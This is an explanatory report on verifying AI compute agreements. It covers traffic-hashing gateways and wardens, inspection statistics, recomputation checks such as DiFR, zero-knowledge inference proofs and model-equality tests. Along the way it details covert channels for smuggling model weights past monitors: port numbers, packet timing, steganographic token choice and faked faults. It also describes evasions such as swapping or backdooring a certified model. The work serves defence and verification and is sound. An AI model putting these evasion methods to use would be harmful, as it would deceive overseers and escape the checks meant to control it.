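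An operator could smuggle data out in the headers, so hashing only the payload is not enough. Some header fields can have almost any value, so nobody could tell afterwards that a value was a message. For example, the computer that opens a connection chooses a port number for it. By choosing 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one, it can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. A data centre that opens connections itself typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits.

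A part of the gateway called the *active warden* overwrites these fields. It sets unused padding to zero and replaces port numbers and starting sequence numbers with random ones. It keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right port. A fixed replacement rule would be easier to check, but an outsider who can predict a connection's sequence numbers may be able to hijack the connection.

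Whoever chose the random numbers could encode a message in them, so the two sides choose them together in a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for instance by publishing the number's hash. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picks 0110 and the inspector 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. Without the commitment, the side that revealed its number last could choose it to produce any result it wanted. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip, and the warden uses them in strict order.

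The time at which a packet leaves can also carry information, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them in batches on a fixed schedule. The operator could still vary the number of packets in each batch. If a batch leaves every 10 milliseconds, a fibre that carries 100 gigabits a second has room for up to 625,000 small packets per batch, so their number could convey about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets for different customers could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending a fixed number of packets for each connection in every batch, in an order set by the warden. The operator could then signal through timing only by choosing when to open or close a connection.

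### How each side watches the other's equipment

A processor that the inspector trusts hashes the payloads and sends the hashes out on a separate fibre. This would worry the operator, because the processor reads customers' messages in plain text and a hidden function could leak them.

The design deals with this using *passive optical splitters*, small glass components with no electronics that divide the light in one fibre between two others. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator knows the traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

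The inspector's processor could still signal by sending hashes slightly early or late, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the operator controls. The operator might use that device to alter the hashes, so another splitter lets the inspector's processor compare the device's output with the hashes it sent. Both sides also use splitters to check that the warden has inserted the agreed random numbers.

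Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the glass splitter, which avoids the dispute over who supplies the chip. A splitter is also much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors. But the inspectors could not take their hash processor home to examine it, because its memory might contain secrets, as with an instrument that has been used on a warhead.

### How many records to challenge

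Suppose a share *p* of the operator's records is false, and the inspector challenges *k* records at random. The chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false and the inspector challenges 3,200, that chance is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

| Share of records that are false | 300 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 32,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
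| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more challenges than a small one to detect the same share. This is an advantage over putting a probe on every GPU. However, a small share of a large data centre's traffic can be a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, so a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would equal only 25 seconds of traffic.

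If the operator hid such a model in one day's traffic, about 0.03% of the data would be false. With records of equal size, 3,200 challenges that day would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one false record. Spreading the theft over 100 days would not help the operator, because the share of false records each day would be 100 times smaller but the inspector would make 100 times as many challenges in total. To raise the chance to 95%, the inspector would need about 10,400 challenges a day, and the checking facility would have to repeat the work behind each one.

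Even then, the inspector may learn of the theft only after the model has left the data centre, so commit-and-challenge is better at deterring violations than at stopping them.

Lost records would cause false alarms. If faulty disks destroyed 1% of an honest operator's records, it would be unable to answer about 32 of 3,200 challenges. A cheating operator could also blame faulty disks for records it withheld. The treaty would probably have to count a missing record as a false one, which would give the operator a good reason to keep a second copy.

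### Storage, bandwidth and cost

Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on a deliberately wasteful case in which each of the 100,000 GPUs produces 2,000 tokens a second, and every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. Over a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and more sensible packaging could reduce the amount of data by several orders of magnitude.

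The inspector would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year if the gateway hashed each packet separately, but only 2 petabytes if it hashed them in groups of 100. But larger groups mean more work for each challenge. If each packet carries one token and the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator then has to produce both questions to explain that hash. With only one hash a month, a single challenge would require repeating a month's work.

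Small groups, like the very short files on the drone, are also easier to guess from their hashes. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens, so if the gateway hashed each token's packet separately and the packaging were predictable, the inspector could read every answer. A chip built for Bitcoin mining can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to guess nearly seven tokens in a row if each next token has about 1,000 plausible choices. The remedy is to put at least ten tokens in each packet or to hash 100 packets together.

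Ordinary hardware could keep up with the traffic, which at 40 gigabytes a second is 320 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits. Other researchers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial network taps to timestamp trades precisely.

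Nobody had built the complete gateway when the design appeared in 2026. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, which is about 8,000 times too slow for the example data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour. They also want security specialists to attack the design, and these attacks may well reveal more problems than building the device would.

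### What the inspector learns and what still gets out

If everything works, the inspector receives only hashes and verdicts, though the number of hashes may show how busy the service is unless the gateway adds dummy traffic. The operator also gives up some privacy because it has to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the treaty requires, so a company that promises to delete them would have to change that promise.

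The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A chatbot usually chooses among several plausible words at random, so an operator could choose words that encode a hidden message. Repeating the computation exposes most of this, but the check has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. More challenges would not help, because each answer would pass the check. This undetected leak could largely defeat the gateway until operators can make a model's computations exactly repeatable.

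Faked faults leak much less. If a server breaks down partway through an answer, the point at which the answer stops can carry up to 13 bits. Judging by Meta's records from training Llama 3, 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, so an operator could send roughly 1,200 bits a day without exceeding the normal failure rate. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take millions of years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about five hours. The warden could mask such signals by interrupting some answers itself, though this would also disrupt service for customers.

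Some outgoing data, such as a GPU's temperature, could not be verified by repeating a computation. The treaty would have to limit how much of this data leaves the data centre. That limit would be easy to check, because the gateway hashes this data along with everything else.

Hidden messages can also enter the data centre. Customers may write whatever they like, so an operator could disguise instructions or data for a forbidden project as ordinary questions. A warden might reword questions without changing their meaning, but that could make the answers worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem to later research.

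The gateway does not detect hidden work whose results stay in the building. Votkinsk differs in this respect because a missile is useless until it leaves the factory, whereas an operator could secretly train a model and keep it on its servers until the treaty ends. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful challenges would show that the GPUs had no time for hidden work. That holds only if the declared work fills nearly all of the GPUs' capacity, which a power meter cannot yet establish.

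The scheme also assumes that all data leaving the building passes through the gateway. An operator could lay another cable, send signals by radio or over the power lines, or have an employee carry a disk out. Inspectors would therefore have to search the building and then monitor its doors, walls and cables. This is harder than keeping out ordinary spies, because the people who control the building are the ones who want to communicate secretly with the machines inside. The scheme doesn't cover data centres that the inspector doesn't know about, since they would have no gateway.

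### Taps between the chips

Inspectors could detect some work whose results never leave the data centre by putting network taps inside it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record a random sample of the data passing between server racks, between servers or between individual AI chips. A trusted computer would then compare these samples with what the declared work should have produced. A hidden training run on many GPUs would send data over these links even if the finished model stayed in the data centre.

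Taps closer to the chips record more traffic but are harder to install. The fastest links between AI chips are proprietary, and some are in the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware to tap them. Precise checks might require a tap for every chip, which could mean millions of devices. Taps farther away miss much of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues would use them mainly to help recompute declared work. Any tap is useless if the data are encrypted and the operator does not share the key.

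Analysing the data that pass between the chips is also an unsolved problem. An inspector who had all the data would still need a method to show that they came only from the declared work, which is much harder than hashing an answer and checking later that the model produces it.

Baker and colleagues' proposal would also require both sides to trust the taps. They suggest simple, published designs, random checks like those for warhead instruments, and physical limits on what the taps can transmit. Optical splitters could make some of these measures unnecessary here too, but engineers do not yet know whether enough light would remain after the split without amplification, according to Cankaya's research note. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, as the note is titled, recommends starting with a demonstration on a system that only runs finished models.

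### Perimeters and a neutral data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed a *digital perimeter*. They describe four kinds:

- An *air gap* cuts all connections to the outside. Couriers bring in encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. This might suit a checking facility but not a chatbot service.
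- *Network verification* hashes all traffic at the boundary, as the gateway does. It can do so again around each *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together, so that an operator would have to defeat two gateways.
- A *cryptographic boundary* encrypts outgoing data with one key from the operator and another from the inspector. A stolen copy is useless without both.
- A combination of the last two both hashes and encrypts the data.

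Encrypting the data twice makes up for the slowness of commit-and-challenge. The operator could send a newly trained model to the checking facility but could not use it elsewhere until it had passed and the inspector had released the key. This gives the inspector considerable power to withhold an expensive model from the operator. Double encryption also does not work for a chatbot's answers, which customers must be able to read immediately. The gateway would therefore have to distinguish answers from models, and an operator might try to disguise a model as answers.

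Harack and colleagues warn that a digital perimeter is imperfect by itself, because an operator could hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, where an inspector would expect random variation. They would therefore combine the perimeter with other evidence, such as power readings.

Both this approach and the gateway need a closed place to check the records. Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the two sides would build, maintain and guard together, preferably in a third country. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. The operator would bring its records and models, and the inspector would bring secret tests. The computers would first confirm that the records matched the hashes, then run the tests, report the result and delete the data. Each side might reserve the right to destroy the centre's memory in an emergency,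 for instance if the host country tried to seize the centre.

In this data centre, the tests would run in the chips' protected mode, so both sides would again have to trust a chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes to avoid this by repeating the work on two sets of machines, one trusted by each side, and comparing the results. A hidden flaw in one set should then make the results differ. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes.

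Some disputes may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor examine the secret records inside the centre and report a single bit, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. But the assessor's memory can't be erased, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for several years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation.

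Work that uses the internet is harder to verify, because a model that searches websites can send and receive data in ways that may be impossible to check. This could exclude many of the tasks customers now give AI systems.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that construction of a neutral centre could start immediately, but they knew of no public solution to its security problems. They believed that no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A neutral centre would be an especially attractive target because it would hold one side's models and the other side's secret tests.

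## A deployed model compared with the one that passed its tests

A government might let a company offer a chatbot to the public only if its model has passed agreed safety tests. Six months later, an inspector wants to know whether the model in service is the one that passed. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that establishes which answers left the data centre, but they leave the question of how to confirm which model produced them to other researchers. A security chip can report the hash of the tested model, but the report is useful only if both sides trust the chip.

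The inspector has three other options. Trusted machines can load the certified weights and repeat a sample of the answers (*recomputation*). The operator can keep the weights secret and send a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. Or the inspector can ask the service questions and compare its answers with the certified model's.

### Why two honest runs differ

Recomputation is complicated because the same weights often give different answers to the same input. Computers round the numbers in a model after every step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

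A GPU's software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the type of chip and the number of requests it is handling, and a different order can change the rounded result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and gave 80 different answers. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

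Special software can fix the order of the additions, so that the same chip always gives the same result. The inspector could then demand an exact match. But operators use several types of GPU and often their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect inspectors will still have to tolerate small differences.

### How DiFR sets the tolerance

A model gives every possible next token a score. The service usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called *temperature* multiplies the random numbers, so a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which a program always generates the same sequence. If the inspector's machines have the seed, they can add the same random numbers the operator did.

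DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", then calculates a gap for each token: the total of the token the trusted machines would have picked, minus the total of the token the operator sent. In this invented example, the temperature is 1:

| Token | Score on trusted machines | Random number | Total | Gap if the operator sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
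| stream | 4.20 | 1.08 | 5.28 | 0.02 |
| brook | 3.10 | 0.50 | 3.60 | 1.70 |

Suppose the operator's GPU calculated 4.98 for "river" and 4.21 for "stream". An honest operator would pick "stream", and the gap would be 0.02. Rounding could not plausibly explain a gap of 1.70.

The trusted machines read the recorded question and answer in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again token by token. DiFR caps very large gaps so that a few outliers cannot dominate. It then averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on different GPUs and software.

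The choice of honest runs determines what the check can detect. For one model, a widely used alternative software package produced gaps about as large as those from a change that Karvonen and colleagues wanted to detect, so they left the package out of the main baseline. An inspector who included it would have had to accept that change too. Under a treaty, the operator would have a reason to argue for including its noisiest equipment.

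### What repeating the answers detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. They also tested a version in which the operator records an *activation fingerprint*, a compressed summary of the numbers inside the model as it writes each token. For Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, the checks needed roughly this many tokens:

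| Change | From the answers alone | With activation fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100–500 | 1–4 |
| Working memory rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | About 4 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Cannot detect |

Fingerprints need fewer tokens because two different models produce different internal numbers even when they pick the same token. But fingerprints do not show how the operator picked the tokens. The operator could write any text it liked, run the certified model over that text afterwards and submit valid fingerprints.

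The largest of the three models was harder to check when the operator and the inspector used different GPUs. The average gap no longer revealed the change in temperature, or a fault that made the model pick randomly between its top two tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps made both detectable again.

These results allow false alarms in up to 1% of honest checks, so a daily check could flag an honest operator three or four times a year. Repeating the check on other answers would clear the operator if the alarm was due to chance, but not if the operator had installed a new type of GPU, because the same gaps would appear every time.

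None of the configurations had retrained weights, the change an inspector has most reason to worry about. A thoroughly retrained model would probably choose different tokens often enough to stand out. But an operator could retrain a model to misbehave only when a question contains a certain phrase. To catch this, the inspector would have to recompute an answer to such a question and score it separately, because one strange answer could barely change an average over thousands of tokens. Finding such an answer by chance takes as many random checks as finding an equally rare false traffic record.

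At a few dollars per million tokens, the computation for checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. The expensive part is providing machines on which the operator is willing to load its weights. If those machines output only a pass or a fail, the inspector learns almost nothing about the model, but a security flaw could expose all of it.

The inspector must also wait until the operator has sent its answers before choosing which ones to check. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the right model only for requests with the temperature set to zero, which are the easiest to check. Hashing all the traffic at a gateway prevents this. The operator also has to show the trusted machines any standing instructions it added to the question, so the machines would detect a change in those instructions.

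### A proof with every answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights never leave the operator's machines. The operator publishes a *commitment*, which works much like a hash of the weights, and proves that the committed weights produced a given answer.

Such a proof can be quicker to check than the computation itself. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the operator multiplies a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result is (19, 22) and (43, 50). The inspector picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and calculates:

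1. The second table times the random pair: 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28, and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38.
2. The first table times those results: 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104, and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236.
3. The claimed result times the random pair: 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104, and 43 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 236.

The last two steps agree. If the operator had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in full takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. The operator must commit to its result before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. Proof systems for AI models use more elaborate versions of this idea that also work without showing the inspector the tables.

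Producing a proof is much slower than running the model. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Beyond Training* (September 2026) judged that proofs still took too much computation to be used for the most advanced models, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

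In November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it worked on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor checked the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

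FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to read the same text. The ratio would be lower for writing an answer, which takes longer than reading one. An inspector could reduce the GPU time by demanding proofs for only one answer in 1,000, chosen after the operator had sent the answers. The proofs would then add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time needed just to read all the texts.

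The inspector can write their own program to check the proofs and run it on their own computer. This avoids relying on equipment that both sides have to trust, such as the warhead instruments and security chips. The performance figures are Anthropic's own. Help Net Security notes that the company does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its code all match.

The inspector also has to know that the commitment belongs to the model that passed the tests. The operator could show this by attaching proofs to the test answers. For 10,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each, generating the proofs would take one H100 about 26 hours. A commitment covers about 16 million requests. After that, the operator has to make a new commitment, and the inspector would need evidence that the new one is for the same weights.

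### What the proof leaves out

Proof systems like FlashProve work with whole numbers, so they cannot directly prove an ordinary model's rounded calculations. The operator has to convert the model to an integer version, which behaves slightly differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, in another such system, the integer version of one 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. With FlashProve, the two versions chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token answer has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no difference.

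Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports an experiment with FlashProve that supports this. None of 192 answers from the ordinary version matched the integer version's preferred token at every position. An operator that wants exact proofs would therefore have to serve the integer version, and the inspector would have to certify it. In Solberg's tests, two models' scores in general knowledge and school mathematics fell by no more than 1.7 percentage points after conversion. Those scores do not show whether a dangerous ability has changed, so the inspector would have to repeat the safety tests.

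A valid proof may also cover only part of the answer. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request, so a different model could have written the text before it. The prototype can also check every token of an answer, but by a looser standard than an exact match. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not check random sampling. Sable covers the whole answer, including the sampling and where the answer stops, and can handle 16,384 tokens.

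However, Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve reveals the model's architecture and that the time taken to produce a proof might leak something about the weights.

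Proving only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in a random sample of a model's layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights, but does not claim that its prototype hides the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking random pieces of the original model's calculations with a tolerance for rounding, so the operator would not need an integer version. Song's scheme also commits the operator to the model's hidden instructions, which a hash of the weights alone would not cover.

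The number of pieces depends on how much cheating the inspector is willing to miss. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random pieces all look correct is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. That is low enough even if the operator can try 2⁶⁴ times. The scheme needs three such samples, or 315 pieces. But an operator that falsifies slightly less than half of the computation is within the permitted limit and passes every time. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 pieces, about 6.6 times as many.

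Song also acknowledges that a dishonest operator could design a computation that passes the checks but skips much of the model's real work, and excludes this case from the scheme's guarantee. Song works alone and has completed proofs only for small models, so other researchers still need to test these claims.

### Asking questions only

If the operator refuses to load its weights elsewhere or produce proofs, the inspector can still send the service prompts as any customer can. The inspector would record the certified model's answers during the inspection and later compare them with the service's. Individual answers will differ because the model picks tokens at random, so the inspector has to compare large samples of answers.

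Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem: do two samples come from the same source? They published a million answers from five models, including rounded and otherwise altered versions, so that others could develop such tests. One of their tests measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates:

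*D* = (average similarity among the reference answers) + (average similarity among the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. With averages of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, *D* is 0.14, which may indicate a different model if the samples are large enough.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that ranks answers by likelihood. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the inspector takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy of the model, then finds the service answer's rank among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common across many questions. For 500 questions, the reference copy would have to generate 50,000 answers. The test also needs the copy's internal scores, so a secret model would have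 to run on trusted machines. Recomputation would then take less computing than this test and be more sensitive. Zhu and colleagues found that their test could not reliably detect weights rounded to 8 bits.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial services that claimed to sell access to well-known models. It compared eight model configurations with the official versions on four sets of questions. For example, one service sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from the official model's. The audit used a 5% significance level, at which an honest service fails one test in 20. An inspector who tested an honest service once a week would therefore raise two or three false alarms a year.

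*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions asked. Suppose an operator has retrained a model to behave differently on one question in 10,000. The inspector would need to ask about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including at least one such question. Even then, the test would probably miss the change, because a single unusual answer hardly affects an average.

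An operator that recognises the inspector's questions can also send them to the certified model and use another model for everyone else. The questions therefore have to look like those of ordinary customers and come from ordinary accounts. The inspector should also avoid repeating questions, which requires a large stock of recorded answers. A stock of 20,000 would last 50 weeks at 400 questions a week.

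Questioning the service reveals little about the weights, and nothing that a paying customer couldn't learn. But a large number of answers can be used for *distillation*, which means training another model on them. Constantin notes that AI developers have accused rivals of doing this this year. A few hundred questions a week would be of little use for distillation, but an inspector who asked millions might arouse suspicion.

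### When the original test was wrong

Even a perfect match shows only that the model in service is the one the inspector tested. Baker and colleagues treat checking whether a safety test is valid as a separate task from confirming which model produced an answer. Suppose testers asked a model for help with a nerve agent only in English and it refused, but it would have answered in another language. Recomputation, a proof and a statistical comparison would all correctly confirm that this model is still in service. They would also confirm this if the operator had trained the model on the test questions to make it pass.

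The inspector therefore needs a way to retest the certified model when somebody discovers a flaw in the old tests. Trusted machines that hold the weights can run the new tests privately. With a commitment to the weights, the operator can run the tests itself and prove that the answers came from the same weights. An inspector who can only query the service can run the new tests on it, but cannot be sure that the certified model is answering, and has no recorded answers to compare with the new ones.

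### Pilots

Two companies are testing parts of this on real hardware. One is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, which says it is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on ways to hash network packets and wipe a computer's memory. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in about August 2026, governments might want to verify, among other things, that the model in service is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

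Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs what Amodo describes as an adversarial testbed, made up of racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's account gives no results for either project. Lucid's testbed could provide evidence missing from most of the experiments so far, because its attackers do not work for the people who designed the checks.

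## Whether stronger verification must reveal more secrets

FlashProve lets an inspector check a model's answers without seeing its weights, but it still reveals the model's architecture. With a power meter, an inspector can exclude far more hidden computation if they may also re-run the declared work, but the operator then has to load its secrets onto other machines. Pessimists expect verification always to involve a choice like this. Their argument has four steps:

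1. An inspector needs information about a system to detect violations.
2. That information also reveals something about the system's design or military value.
3. Nobody can completely separate the two.
4. States therefore either accept weak verification or refuse to sign an agreement.

The conclusion holds only if the leak is also large compared with the assurance it provides, because a small leak may be acceptable in exchange for an agreement.

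### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Two rivals could save money by agreeing to avoid an arms race, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but it refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival in a war.

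In the model, an operator could secretly build weapons, and an inspector could respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that the operator must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*

- *τ* is the chance that the inspector notices an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded.
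- *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, such as a year.
- *S* is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting.
- *G* is what the operator would gain from having the weapons, compared with being punished.
- *k* is the cost of the attempt.
- *δ*, a little below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

The *security requirement* sets an upper limit on monitoring. If the inspector learns too much, attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal, and the operator will not let the inspectors in.

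For example, suppose peace is worth 10 in total. A conflict now would leave the inspector with 6 and the operator with 3, but an operator that already had the weapons would get 9. An attempt costs 0.05 and has a 10% chance of success, *δ* is 0.9, and spies alone notice 10% of attempts. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from the operator to the inspector:

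| Shift per 10 points of detection | Detection the inspector needs | Most detection the operator can allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 52% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 54% | 56% | Only just |
| 0.20 | 61% | 33% | No |

In the top row, inspections reveal nothing that would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the operator can allow more monitoring. In the bottom row, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

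The proof may not apply to AI, because in the model arming is purely an expense, while training a powerful AI system can also earn money. If the attempt in the example brought in 0.5 instead of costing 0.05, even guaranteed detection would not deter the operator. An agreement on AI may therefore need penalties larger than the loss of the agreement.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and that his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had to examine both the office and the palaces to be sure that Iraq was complying, but the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials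 took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI company or government that refuses an inspection may likewise be protecting something other than a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a ship that takes years to build in an open dockyard is hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Inspections can also reveal a country's weaknesses, and Britain opposed them partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

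The INF Treaty is the most encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much less access. At the missile factory, a sensor could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the permitted ones' technical details.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off clearly mattered in all three periods, but the governments also had other reasons to arm, so not all of that spending can be attributed to secrecy.

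Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. They found that states almost never manage to limit a technology whose military and civilian versions look alike and that is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it. Daley puts large AI data centres somewhere between this zone and missile silos. These data centres are big and use a lot of power, but the same building may serve customers, spies and the army.

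### How one improvement can worsen another problem

Daley's main claim is that the problems of AI verification make one another worse. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. An operator that fears spying will limit the data it provides, which leaves the inspector less certain. Opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the operator more afraid of spying.

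Better software for analysing the data could make this worse. It would help the inspector recognise a forbidden run, but it might also reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. An inspector who keeps the data can analyse it again with future software, so the operator must also consider leaks that are not yet possible. In the example above, software that doubled the shift from 0.10 to 0.20 without improving detection would make the deal impossible.

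Real software would improve detection too, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. Daley has no measurements of this. Coe and Vaynman argue that an improvement in monitoring, spy satellites, made the SALT I agreement on nuclear missiles possible after similar talks failed in 1964. But satellites needed no access to the other side's bases. Daley's warning applies more to equipment inside the operator's building, which includes most of the monitors proposed for AI.

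Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means that the monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the operator should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. The gateway's glass splitters partly provide this by giving the operator a copy of every hash that leaves the building. But filterability cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining those hashes with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

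Daley also wants both sides to test possible evasions together before negotiations begin. In the nuclear test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on unsettled questions of geology and engineering. Joint tests could show how difficult an evasion is, though politicians would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

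### Showing only the verdict

The most direct reply to the pessimists is to give the inspector only the test result, as the zero-knowledge warhead protocol tries to do. Harack's essay *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026) argues that protected chips now make this possible for AI. Both sides can read the test program in advance, but nobody can check what a human inspector will remember and repeat.

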